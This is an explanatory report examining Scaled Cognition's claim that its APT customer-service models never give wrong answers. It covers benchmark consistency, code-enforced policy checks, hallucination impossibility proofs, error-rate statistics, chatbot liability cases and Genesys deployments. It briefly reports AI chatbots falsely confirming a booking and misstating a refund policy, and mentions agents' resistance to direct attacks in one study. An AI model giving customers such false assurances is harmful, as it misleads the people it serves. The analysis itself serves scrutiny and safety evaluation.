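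These are also average scores, and models still score lower when they must succeed every time. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, from a competition for in-car assistants, lists both measures. Among the organisers' reference models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three attempts, at 58%, compared with 67% for a single attempt. On the tasks that test for hallucination, which are closest to Scaled Cognition's main claim, GPT-5 had the best pass^3 at 60%, meaning it failed at least once on two in five tasks. The list includes no models from the second half of 2026.

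Consistent success is even rarer on harder professional work. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that the best model fully solved 21.5% of accounting tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model solved more than 2.6% all eight times. Accounting is very different from changing a flight, so these results are better evidence of general models' consistency than of their fitness for customer service.

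APT could still have a large lead at pass^50. GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 airline tasks in all three attempts, a pass^3 of about 70%, but three successes are weak evidence that a model would succeed 50 times in a row. A model that succeeds 95% of the time gets three in a row right 86% of the time and 50 in a row only 8% of the time. GPT-5.5's pass^50 could easily be below the 46.7% that the company's claim requires of the best rival. Controls that rule out certain errors in every conversation would also make the most difference over many repetitions.

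However, APT's lead has probably shrunk if the company measured it against an older model. The number of airline tasks solved every time rose by roughly half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which came out less than five months apart. If a rival that scored 46.7% on the company's test improved by the same proportion, it would reach about 69%, and even a perfect score for APT would be only about 45% higher.

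## Can any model be guaranteed not to give a wrong answer?

Nobody can guarantee that an AI customer service agent will never be wrong, but software can rule out certain mistakes. For example, if a bank's software blocks every credit that breaks the bank's rules, the agent cannot issue one. The agent can still misunderstand the customer or repeat an error in the bank's records.

The public claims about APT differ in how many of these mistakes they cover. Khosla's "a model that will not give you a wrong answer" covers all of them. Scaled Cognition itself promised two things, "eliminating hallucinations and guaranteeing policy-adherent performance". An agent could keep both promises and still give a wrong answer by accurately reading out a wrong record. Anthony Platanios, the company's VP of research, made the narrowest claim, telling Weights & Biases that "for the kinds of things that we can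 never get wrong", performance stays at 100% however many times you try.

Only Platanios's version of the claim fits the public evidence, which supports it indirectly. Other researchers have built controls that stop particular errors every time, so his claim is believable. But the customer story that quotes him doesn't list the errors the company guarantees against, so a bank can't tell whether the guarantee covers the ones it worries about.

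### What software can and cannot rule out

When a bank customer disputes an $84.20 charge from a hotel where she never stayed, the software can reject any account number that isn't in the bank's records. It can refuse her a temporary credit because the charge is over the $50 limit. It can also stop the agent from saying that the dispute is open before the dispute system has returned a case number.

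AI apps sometimes give false confirmations. In *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导*, an article for China's Legal Daily, Zhang (2026) describes a diner in Zhenjiang who asked an AI app to reserve a restaurant table in May 2026. The app confirmed the booking and explained what to tell the staff on arrival, but it had no way of making a booking. A rule that let the app confirm only after a reply from a booking system would have prevented this.

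Other mistakes would pass every one of these checks:

- **A misheard request.** The customer says that the hotel charge isn't hers and that she needs her card for a trip. The agent treats this as a report of a stolen card and blocks it, which it has permission to do.
- **The wrong record.** The agent disputes the $48.20 grocery charge instead. Because that charge is under $50, the software also lets the agent give her a temporary credit for groceries she really bought.
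- **Bad data.** The hotel charged her card 50 days ago, but the card system shows the charge as 70 days old. The agent applies the 60-day limit correctly and turns her down.
- **A badly written policy.** The bank meant to allow 60 days from the date of the statement, but whoever wrote the rule counted from the date of the charge. The agent wrongly refuses every customer caught in the gap, and would do so in 50 attempts out of 50.

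The agent can reduce the risk by asking "Do you want to dispute the $84.20 charge from the hotel?" before it acts. That would catch most cases where it has the wrong record and many misheard requests, although a customer in a hurry may say yes without reading the question. It would not catch a wrong date or a wrong rule.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the policies for three tests of AI agents and estimated that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. These included 42 of the 51 in τ²-bench, the customer service test. Nearly all needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. The total is rough because it depends on the researchers' judgement and because an AI model wrote one of the three policies, the medical one.

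τ²-bench's ban on giving information that came from neither the user nor the tools is one of the rules that code could not enforce. Giving such information is close to a definition of hallucination, so the company seems to promise something in its press release that plain code can't deliver. Hong and colleagues do accept fixed reply templates as a way to enforce some rules, and copying from records, as APT seems to do, should stop an agent from inventing an amount or a case number. But an agent can still invent a reason when it explains something in its own words. The claim to eliminate hallucinations is plausible for copied values, but nobody has publicly shown that it holds for the sentences around them.

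Developers can sometimes rewrite a vague rule so that code can enforce it, but the new rule may be worse for customers. A rule in τ²-bench forbids the airline's agent from offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest instead blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Under that rule, a passenger who writes "I want something for my trouble" would get no compensation.

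### What the impossibility proofs assume

Two well-known papers appear to rule out a model that never hallucinates, but their theorems are narrower than their titles.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) examines arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. The paper assumes a calibrated model, which produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text. Since some true facts never appeared in the training text, the model has to leave some probability for facts it hasn't seen. It can't distinguish these unseen facts from the far more numerous plausible falsehoods, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

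For at least 99% of possible training sets, their simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n.

Here M is the share of training documents whose fact appears nowhere else, C measures how far the model is from being calibrated, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of documents. If half of the facts appear only once in 100 million documents and falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 49.9% of its statements of this type. If C is 0.45, the minimum falls to about 5%.

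Developers can therefore avoid the bound by making the model less calibrated, and the second stage of training often does this. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. They assumed that the training text has no errors, that the model receives no prompt, and that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), which derives further bounds, notes that without an extra assumption about how probable the facts are, the bound no longer constrains the model once the training text is large enough.

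Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They still concluded that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through just the first stage of training. As an example of a system that would not hallucinate, they describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

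The bank's agent resembles that program. It can look up the hotel charge, an arbitrary fact that no model could have learned in training. Kalai and Vempala call mistakes about a supplied source "closed-domain" hallucinations, and found no clear statistical reason why they must occur. If software can check replies against the source, it can discard the wrong ones, though a paraphrase is harder to check than an amount.

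Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used a different argument, which applies to any model that a computer can run. They imagined a world in which every question has one correct answer, and counted a model as hallucinating if, however long it trains, it still gets at least one question wrong. Their proof lists all the models and all the questions, and then chooses the correct answers so that each model fails. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

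| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | **No** |
| Correct answer | No | No | Yes |

Each correct answer is the opposite of the bold one on the diagonal, so Model 1 gets question 1 wrong, Model 2 gets question 2 wrong, and so on for every model in the endless list. A slightly longer construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

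But the correct answer to question 1 is "no" only because Model 1 answered "yes". Whether an account shows an $84.20 charge doesn't depend on what any model answers. The theorem rules out a perfect general problem solver, which would have to be right in every conceivable world, but not an agent that reads one bank's records correctly. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that get outside help from databases or programmed rules, though they say that how far such help can scale is an open question. A model that gets infinitely many questions wrong can also make very few errors in practice, if almost nobody asks those questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of inevitability can't explain the trouble people have with real models.

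Xu and colleagues' argument still applies to a model that is allowed to decline, if it answers even one question outside its training data. They can construct a world in which that answer is wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) describes the result as a trade-off. A system can avoid all errors by declining, but in rich enough areas of mathematics no program can do so and still say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. This limit does not apply where a program can settle every question, for example by searching a finite list of card charges.

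### What it costs to decline

An agent could satisfy Khosla's claim by passing every customer to a member of staff, but it would be useless. A low error rate therefore means little unless the company also publishes the share of requests the agent completes.

Developers have some control over this balance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models with an adjustable reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming overall performance, particularly in larger models.

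Declining even a small share of requests would create a lot of work for staff at the scale Scaled Cognition expects. Its release forecast more than a billion automated customer service interactions over the following twelve months. If the agent declined 1% of them and a person spent ten minutes on each declined request, that would take about 1.7 million staff hours a year, roughly the work of 950 full-time employees. Declining can also harm the customer. If the agent tells her to call back and she forgets, she may miss the 60-day limit.

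### How many conversations would it take to prove the claim?

A company that can't prove that an error is impossible has to estimate how often it happens. Suppose the true error rate is p and someone checks N randomly chosen conversations. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/N.

If checkers find no errors in 1,000 conversations, Scaled Cognition can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million checked conversations without an error, or about 4.7 million if the checkers found one.

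An error rate of one in a million conversations would be excellent for a customer service department, but it would not mean that the model never gives a wrong answer. At a billion conversations a year, it would still produce 1,000 errors, or nearly three a day.

Benchmarks are far too small to show that a model will never give a wrong answer. If a model completed each of Princeton's 26 cleaned airline tasks correctly 50 times, those 1,300 conversations without an error would put an upper limit of about 0.23% on its error rate. Even that limit would apply only to those 26 tasks, because repeating them doesn't test how the model handles other requests.

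Scaled Cognition's customers should have enough conversations, since a billion a year is about 2.7 million a day. Checking them is harder, because three million conversations at one minute each would take 50,000 hours. Klein has remarked that the true error rate is often five times what a client has seen. If reviewers likewise noticed only one error in five, they would need to check 15 million conversations.

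A program can easily compare every amount in the agent's replies with the bank's records, so the company could show a very low rate for that type of error. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether the agent understood the customer. If the software makes a type of error impossible, the company could publish the rule and the proof instead of a sample, although testers would still have to look for bugs.

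### Apollo-1 and fenced general models

Like Scaled Cognition, AUI (Augmented Intelligence), which Ohad Elhelo and Ori Cohen founded in 2017, sells guarantees. Its model, Apollo-1, combines a language model's fluency with symbolic rules, which are explicit instructions that a program can follow and a person can read. According to AUI's *Generative AI Hits a Wall on τ‑Bench; Apollo‑1 Breaks Through*, a reasoning component built partly on such rules makes the decisions instead of a transformer, and the system logs each decision so that staff can inspect it. In *Welcoming Zac Maufe to AUI*, Elhelo (2025) wrote of bookings, payments and claims "executed with guarantees".

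AUI reports a preliminary score of 90.8–92.5% for Apollo-1 on the airline tasks of τ-bench, compared with 60% for Claude 4 Sonnet. AUI promised to release the full results in November 2025, but on another page with the same preliminary figures it gives the date as December.

Even setting aside the test's faulty tasks, Apollo-1 is sometimes wrong. AUI calculates that a model with a 60% success rate would complete all 50 airline tasks in a row about once in 125 billion tries. By the same calculation, Apollo-1 would do so only 0.8% to 2% of the time. In AUI's own trial on live Google Flights data, Apollo-1 completed 83% of 111 scenarios and failed about 19. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 22%, but symbolic rules evidently didn't prevent every kind of mistake by Apollo-1.

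AUI also has a $750 million valuation, but the figure means something different from Scaled Cognition's. AUI raised $20 million through a SAFE, an agreement in which investors pay now and receive shares later (AUI, 2025). The $750 million is a cap, the highest valuation at which their money converts into shares, so it doesn't show that anyone would pay that price for the company today.

A business can also put rule checks around a general model. Such checks can provide a real guarantee, although Khosla dismissed the quick route of adding "a layer on top" of a leading model. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) translated the enforceable parts of τ²-bench's policies into 45 rules in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Their software tests each call against the live database and the record of earlier events before the call runs, so a customer or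 model can't get a call through just by claiming to have approval. The researchers proved that the software allows a call only if the written rules permit it.

They tried this with five open Qwen models. Agents running without the checks made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, and agents running with them made none. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% without the checks to 68.9% when the software only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also explained which rule the agent had broken. The second drop was small enough to be due to chance.

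As the $84.20 example suggests, the guarantee holds only if the database is accurate, the rules are right and every important call goes through the checker. An AI judge still found policy violations in 6.5% of conversations when refusals came with explanations, down from 9.7% without any checks. Some of those violations may be the judge's mistakes, but the judge also looked at requirements that the formal rules left out.

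Strict rules can also make an agent nearly useless. In a separate test of resistance to attacks, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Better models also reduce violations, but more gradually than code does. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on τ²-bench, the share of runs that broke a rule fell from 52% to 20%. Code eliminated violations of the rules it could enforce, without reducing the number of tasks completed. The checks can also add little delay. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a median of 0.72 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once.

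So a bank doesn't need APT or Apollo-1 to stop an agent from breaking its $50 rule. It would need another reason to buy either product, such as that it ties what the agent says to the records, attempts fewer forbidden actions or costs less to run. A fairer comparison for either product would be a general model with the same rules enforced in code, rather than one with only a prompt.

### Who is liable for a wrong answer?

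The best-known ruling on a service chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said he couldn't, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

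A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the Air Canada case, and Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha note in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that it doesn't bind courts in South Africa, where they practise. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) explains that a company must take reasonable care to ensure its statements are accurate and not misleading, but the tribunal did not require perfection. A bank with strong controls might therefore have a better defence than Air Canada did, even if its agent made a mistake.

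More recent rulings on general AI services have differed. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim against the developer of an AI app that had given a user the wrong address for a university campus and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The court held that the app's promise did not bind the developer and that liability required fault, according to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*. In June a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements about two publishers in its AI search summaries. Google said it would appeal, according to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*. Neither case involved a company's own service agent, so *Moffatt* remains the closer precedent for a bank.

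A bank may owe the customer something even if its agent had no authority to make a promise. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* notes that a message to a chatbot may invoke a legal right or start a legally required process. If the customer reports the hotel charge and the agent doesn't pass the report on, the bank could miss a legal deadline for handling it.

The newest law is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and claimants don't have to prove carelessness, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The UK's Law Commission proposed similar treatment in October, but its consultation is still open. The directive applies to harms such as personal injury, damaged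 property and lost data, and now includes medically recognised psychological harm, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A patient injured by a prescription refill error might have a claim against the software's maker, but a customer who only lost $84.20 would probably have to rely on other law.

The contract between the bank and its supplier determines how they share the cost of a successful claim. Scaled Cognition did not mention compensation for wrong answers in its funding announcement, though individual contracts may provide some. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London launched insurance through a start-up called Armilla for businesses facing claims from people harmed by an AI product that didn't perform as it should.

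## Who uses the model, and how large is the market it is aimed at?

Most of the public information about APT's users comes from Genesys. Its call-centre software, Genesys Cloud, sends each call or chat to a bot or a member of staff and keeps a record of it. Genesys (2026) says more than 7,500 organisations use the software for over 33 billion conversations a year. Genesys can bring Scaled Cognition far more customers than its 50 people could find alone, but Genesys also decides which model those customers get.

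### What Genesys built on APT

When Scaled Cognition and Genesys announced their partnership and Genesys's investment in October 2025, APT-1 was not yet part of Genesys Cloud. Genesys already sold AI Guides, which let a business set up "semi-autonomous" agents without writing code, and it wanted a model that could handle longer jobs.

In a blog post about the partnership, Genesys gave the example of a customer who disputes a charge. An agent built on an ordinary language model would sympathise and explain what happens next, but the refund would depend on later steps elsewhere. An agent built on a large action model, the industry's term for a model trained to choose actions as well as words, would check the customer's identity, post the credit, verify it and confirm it in one conversation. The comparison overstates APT's advantage, because ordinary agents can make API calls too.

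Genesys (2026) launched the resulting product, Agentic Virtual Agent, on 10 February 2026, with APT-1 inside. It went on general sale in March.

Suppose a phone company's customer calls because her bill has doubled. Genesys Cloud routes her call to the agent, following steps the phone company has set up. Speech recognition software turns her words into text. APT identifies her request, looks up the bill and finds a roaming charge. If the rules allow a credit, the agent applies it and tells her the new total. Otherwise, it can transfer her to a member of staff. Managers set the agent's permissions in AI Studio, and Genesys says they can also see how the agent reached its decisions.

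Genesys charges for AI in tokens, which here are units of payment, not pieces of text. Genesys' *AI resource consumption billing scenarios* lists each interaction with the agent at 1.2 tokens, compared with 0.5 for the company's older Virtual Agent. A token is $1.00 on a monthly plan in Genesys' September 2025 price list, so an interaction costs $1.20, though large customers probably negotiate a discount. The full charge applies as soon as a call enters a flow that contains the agent, even if the flow never uses it.

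### Which customers are in production?

At the February launch, Genesys said that M&T Bank, Banco Pichincha, a Fortune 500 healthcare company and a Fortune 50 retailer were "exploring" the agent, which could mean anything from a few meetings to a pilot. DNB, Norway's largest financial services group, gave a favourable quotation for the same announcement. In November, according to Genesys, DNB was still only planning to deploy the agent, although it was already using a different Genesys tool that assists human staff.

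Other organisations have gone further. Genesys described two users in its June results (Genesys, 2026) and added several names in September (Genesys, 2026). The table shows the latest public status of each.

| Organisation | Status | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Utility Warehouse | Live by June 2026 | Containment doubled |
| Electrolux | Using it with other Genesys tools by June 2026 | Customer sentiment up 47 points, technology costs down 70% |
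| Riachuelo | Had replaced its old chatbot by September 2026 | "Retention" up from 30% to 84%, satisfaction up 60 points |
| Zeppelin Rental | Introducing it in September 2026 | None |
| Global Payments, MTN South Africa, UOL, Charles Sturt University | "Choosing" it in September 2026 | None for any one of them |
| DNB | Planning to deploy it in November 2026 | Targets only |
| M&T Bank, Banco Pichincha | "Exploring" it in February 2026 | None |

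Utility Warehouse, a British company that sells households several utilities, got its agents running in three weeks and doubled its containment, the share of conversations that end without involving a member of staff. Genesys did not publish the starting figure, and a rise from 10% to 20% would be much less useful than one from 40% to 80%. Utility Warehouse also moved to a single platform in the same project, which may account for some of the improvement.

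Riachuelo, a Brazilian fashion retailer, has the most impressive results, but Genesys seems to have credited the same productivity gain there to two sets of products. In June it reported a 400% rise in productivity and an 11-point rise in customer satisfaction. It credited a group of tools that included Agent Copilot, which assists human staff, and did not mention Agentic Virtual Agent. In September it credited the new agent with a productivity gain of more than 400% and a 60-point rise in satisfaction. The two satisfaction scores may cover different customers, such as everyone who contacted the retailer in one case and only chat users in the other.

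The "retention" figure, which rose from 30% to 84% with the new chatbot, is also unclear. Genesys probably means containment, the share of chats that a bot handles without passing them to staff, because Brazilian companies often use the Portuguese word for retention, *retenção*, in that sense. A chatbot is unlikely to have raised the share of shoppers who stay with a clothing chain by that much. If the figure does measure containment, 84% is a very good result.

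These figures are evidence that businesses find the product useful, which matters to investors, but they hardly test the claim that it doesn't hallucinate, because none of them measures how often the agent said something false or broke a rule. An agent that confidently gave wrong answers could have high containment, at least until customers found out the answers were wrong.

The Next Web reported in June that Fortune 500 companies in financial services, healthcare, telecoms and insurance were also using Scaled Cognition's APT in production, but it didn't name them. Banks often don't let suppliers use their names, so this isn't suspicious in itself. But without names, the public can't check how APT performs at a bank, the setting the founders use most often in their examples.

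### A billion interactions in twelve months

Scaled Cognition's forecast of more than a billion automated interactions in twelve months is ambitious. CarMax, a large American car retailer, uses Genesys's AI to support more than 7 million interactions a year. Reaching a billion would take roughly 140 companies of that size, even if each automated every conversation.

A billion interactions is about 3% of the conversations that already pass through Genesys Cloud each year, so the forecast isn't absurd. But it doesn't fit well with Genesys's revenue. At $1.20 each, a billion interactions would bring in $1.2 billion. Sugue (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Genesys Cloud hits USD $3 billion ARR on AI growth*, that annual recurring revenue from all of Genesys Cloud's AI products had only just passed $500 million in the company's third quarter. Even if all of that came from Agentic Virtual Agent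 at the list price, it would pay for only about 417 million interactions a year.

Large discounts and growth could each explain part of the gap. Genesys's AI revenue rose by more than 50% in a year, and CX Today's *Genesys Puts AI Trust at the Center of Its Agentic CX Strategy* reports that the number of AI-powered conversations on the platform rose by more than 120%. Scaled Cognition also sells to businesses directly, and developers can get APT-1 through the model host Baseten.

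The wording of the forecast may explain more, because it covers interactions automated by companies that use the models, which could include conversations those companies automate with older bots. If so, one very large customer could add hundreds of millions of interactions while using APT for a small fraction of them. Genesys did not report in its September results how many conversations Agentic Virtual Agent had handled, which would be much more informative than the forecast.

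### APT-2 and Voice

Scaled Cognition has released at least two products since the funding round. The first was APT-2, which became available in Agentic Virtual Agent on 2 September 2026, more than 15 months after the company applied for the trademark.

The new model can take in longer instructions and keep track of longer conversations. According to Genesys, in tests it began its replies up to 50% faster than APT-1, and its accuracy across languages was about 20% better. The accuracy figure is ambiguous because a 20% improvement on a score of 60%, for example, could mean 72% or 80%. Genesys did not publish the underlying scores or name the languages.

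Genesys also said it expects APT-2 to improve "factual grounding" and reduce the kinds of failure that erode customers' trust. If APT-1 had eliminated hallucinations, there would have been little grounding left to improve. This may just be standard wording for a product upgrade, but it is also consistent with a model that makes some errors impossible and others less common.

The other product, Voice, turns text into speech. Scaled Cognition launched it in October 2026 with support for more than 25 languages and a 70-millisecond delay before speech begins, Digital IT News reported on 20 October. It works with agents from other suppliers, so a business can buy it without using APT. The company charges $9 per million characters to use Voice over the internet, or $1 per million to run it on the customer's own computers.

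An agent that speaks for three minutes during a call uses about 2,700 characters, at about 900 characters a minute. The table compares what that would cost with Voice and with two rivals, using prices from Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2.1* and Speechify's *Text to speech pricing*.

| Service | Price per million characters | Three minutes of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, on the customer's computers | $1 | 0.3 cents, plus the cost of the computers |
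| Speechify, lowest price | $6 | 1.6 cents |
| Voice, over the internet | $9 | 2.4 cents |
| Microsoft | $22 | 5.9 cents |

Voice is therefore much cheaper than Microsoft's service, though not the cheapest available. The difference of about 3.5 cents a call is small compared with the $1.20 that Genesys charges for an interaction. But it would matter at the scale the company forecasts, because using Voice instead of Microsoft's service for a billion such calls would save about $35 million.

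Scaled Cognition also says that Voice reads out account numbers and confirmation codes exactly as APT verified them. This matters because a speech model could garble a number that APT had copied correctly. But written numbers can be ambiguous, so Voice has to interpret them before speaking and can get them wrong. In the company's own example, Voice reads "Pay 1/2 by 1/2" as "pay half by January second", but most British customers would take the date to be 1 February.

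Buyers can compare Voice with its rivals in a blind listening test on Scaled Cognition's website. Listeners choose which of two clips they prefer, so the test measures how pleasant the voice is more than whether it reads numbers correctly. Seven weeks before Voice launched, Genesys announced that it would add voices from another company, ElevenLabs, to Agentic Virtual Agent, so its investment in Scaled Cognition evidently doesn't stop it from buying elsewhere.

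### How big is the outsourcing market?

The company's longer-term target is business process outsourcing, in which businesses pay other firms to handle work such as customer service, IT support, HR or finance. The idea is that businesses will take this work back from outsourcers and give it to AI agents they control. The Next Web put the outsourcing market at $600 billion without giving a source or a breakdown.

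*Voice Agents 2.0* (2025), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, values the call-centre market at $314 billion, which is about half the $600 billion figure for outsourcing. But the $314 billion may include the many call centres that companies run themselves, which aren't outsourced, so the share of the $600 billion that APT could compete for today is probably well under half.

Both figures are also higher than what a software company could earn, because outsourcing bills are largely wages. Suppose an outsourcer charges a bank $5 for a call, and an AI agent can handle the same call for $1.20. Spending on that call falls by 76%. If spending fell that much on every task in a $600 billion market, $144 billion would be left for all the software suppliers together. Whenever Genesys made the sale, it would keep part of Scaled Cognition's share.

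Outsourcers will not necessarily lose the work either, because they can buy the same technology. A company profile on SuperbCrew, a start-up news site, lists them among Scaled Cognition's target customers. The Japanese outsourcer transcosmos already uses Genesys Cloud's AI and saves more than 10,000 hours a year on the notes and other tasks that follow a call. That is roughly the work of six full-time employees, so the effect on jobs there appears small so far. An AI agent that handled whole calls could replace many more people.

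Moving beyond customer service will take time. SiliconANGLE reports that Scaled Cognition plans to extend its platform to areas such as finance, where software can copy and compare exact amounts from a supplier's invoice and a purchase order. HR looks harder because, although software can check how many days of leave an employee has left, a complaint about a manager requires judgement, which APT's controls can't supply.

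### How much of the work AI finishes

The average success rate for self-service is only 22%, according to a November 2025 report by the research firm Gartner that Genesys quoted at the launch. Genesys had a product to sell, but the low success rate helps explain why a business would pay $1.20 for an agent when an older bot costs about two cents per chat.

The price per interaction understates the cost of each settled request, because Genesys also charges when the agent fails. At $1.20 per interaction, a settled request costs $5.45 if the agent settles 22% of the requests it receives, $2.40 if it settles 50%, and $1.43 if it settles 84%. When the agent fails, the business also has to pay a person to finish the job.

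If a person costs $5 per call, as in the invented example, the agent saves money only when

5r > 1.20,

which means that it has to settle more than 24% of requests. A business at Gartner's average would lose a little money, while one that achieved Riachuelo's 84% would save $3 per request. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make a large difference to profits near the break-even point, which is a good commercial argument for a product like APT.

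This calculation can fail if customers want to speak to a person. In October 2026, Five9, another maker of call-centre software, published a survey of 3,000 consumers in the US, the UK and Germany. Of those surveyed, 48% said they try to use AI as little as possible when they need customer service. The most common reason for abandoning it, given by 46%, was that it repeatedly misunderstood them. APT's controls help least with this complaint.

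The survey also shows that containment is a flawed measure, because it counts customers who give up and close the chat without getting help. They may call back the next day, and the business will pay for a second conversation, or they may go to a competitor. DNB's targets for the agent are more informative. DNB expects customers to handle about 20% more of the interactions that would otherwise need an adviser, and it wants to resolve 80% to 90% of requests at first contact as it expands automation.

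Customers seem to trust AI more when they can see a way to reach a person. Trust in AI to resolve a problem was 26% without that option and 55% with it. Five9 sells software for human staff as well as AI, so the result suits its business, but the difference is large.

Five9's chief executive, Amit Mathradas, told investors in November that some customers in regulated industries were keeping or adding human agents while they expanded their use of AI, according to MarketBeat's *Five9 Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Five9's quarterly AI revenue nearly doubled in a year, to about $45 million, and its customers also bought more licences for staff. AI may be handling simple requests, or calls that companies used to miss, without yet causing large staff cuts. This evidence comes from one supplier's customers, and outsourcers in countries with large call-centre industries may fare differently.

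### What the investors are betting on

Khosla justifies the investment by arguing that Scaled Cognition took a difficult route that competitors avoided, and that a business whose agents take real actions needs reliability above everything else. He has also backed Pramaana Labs, another start-up that aims to make AI verifiable. He seems to be betting more broadly that companies will pay for AI they can check, and that the general labs won't provide it soon enough.

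Roth said that when a system makes mistakes 30% of the time, complex problems go unresolved and customers don't come back. He claimed that his company's models resolve most issues and save "hundreds of millions" in operating costs. The Next Web's report does not specify how many clients share those savings or over what period.

Neither The Next Web nor SiliconANGLE gives a revenue figure for Scaled Cognition in its coverage of the round, so outsiders can't value the company as a multiple of revenue, the usual method. For a rough comparison, Five9 agreed in November to pay $325 million for Level AI, which sells AI tools for call centres and had about $20 million in annual recurring revenue, growing by about 50% a year. That price is a little over 16 times revenue. At the same multiple, a company valued at $750 million would need about $46 million in annual recurring revenue.

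Scaled Cognition could earn $46 million if each of the billion interactions in its forecast brought in 4.6 cents, about 4% of Genesys's list price. This seems achievable if the forecast is right and APT handles most of the interactions. If APT handled only 100 million, the company would need 46 cents for each, or about 40% of Genesys's list price. The comparison is only a rough guide to how much the valuation depends on the forecast, because investors may accept a higher multiple for an AI lab if they expect it to grow faster.

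### The case against

General models are the most obvious threat. They have become much more consistent within months, and a business can prevent many of the same errors by surrounding them with coded rules. Their makers also sell service agents directly. Google charges for its agents by the session, plus a quarter of a cent per second once a voice conversation passes five minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Customer Experience Agent Studio Pricing*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it charges 3.8 cents a minute for voice on its call-centre platform, so a five-minute call costs 19 cents plus phone charges. These prices may not cover the same features as Genesys's $1.20, but they show how much room the largest companies have to compete on price.

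A business that builds on Google's platform also gets new models automatically. Google Cloud's *CX Agent Studio release notes* (2026) say that Google will retire its Gemini 2.5 models on 23 December and move agents that still use them to Gemini 3 models in January. The drawback for a bank is that an agent that passed all its tests in December could behave differently in January. Google tells customers to upgrade and test before the deadline. Scaled Cognition offers the option of running APT on the customer's own computers, which could let a bank keep the same model for years and so give Scaled Cognition an advantage.

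Genesys could also replace APT. When it announced the partnership, its platform already supported Genesys's own models, open-source models and leading general models through Amazon. LeMagIT's *Genesys ouvre sa plateforme aux agents IA dédiés à la relation client* (2026) reported that Genesys opened the platform to specialised service agents from other companies in September 2026. Its partners now include Sierra, whose agents compete with Agentic Virtual Agent. A Genesys customer unhappy with APT may therefore be able to try a rival without leaving Genesys.

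Five days after Scaled Cognition announced its funding, Genesys bought Pinkfish, which may reduce Genesys's need for APT in simpler cases. Pinkfish turns a plain-language description of a task into an automation that runs the same way every time, according to No Jitter, a trade publication. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at the research firm Valoir, told No Jitter that a workflow is faster and cheaper when it doesn't have to call a language model. Genesys may not need APT to tell a customer where her order is, for example. APT would still be useful for working out what a customer wants when the request is less straightforward, and for choosing the right automation.

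Activant Capital found that voice-agent systems become tied to one supplier's identifiers and workflow logic, so a company that switches suppliers has to rebuild them and retrain its staff. But for businesses that use APT through Genesys, this mostly protects Genesys. The phone company's flows, permissions and customer records are in Genesys Cloud, and Genesys could replace the model while leaving most of them in place. It would still have to test the new model on every customer's policies, which would be a lot of work if those customers had come to rely on APT's guarantees.

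Genesys owns shares in Scaled Cognition, which gives it some reason to keep using the company's model, though probably not enough if competing models became better. Scaled Cognition is in a stronger position with businesses that buy from it directly, build their agents with its tools and run APT on their own computers, because they would have to replace the whole system themselves.
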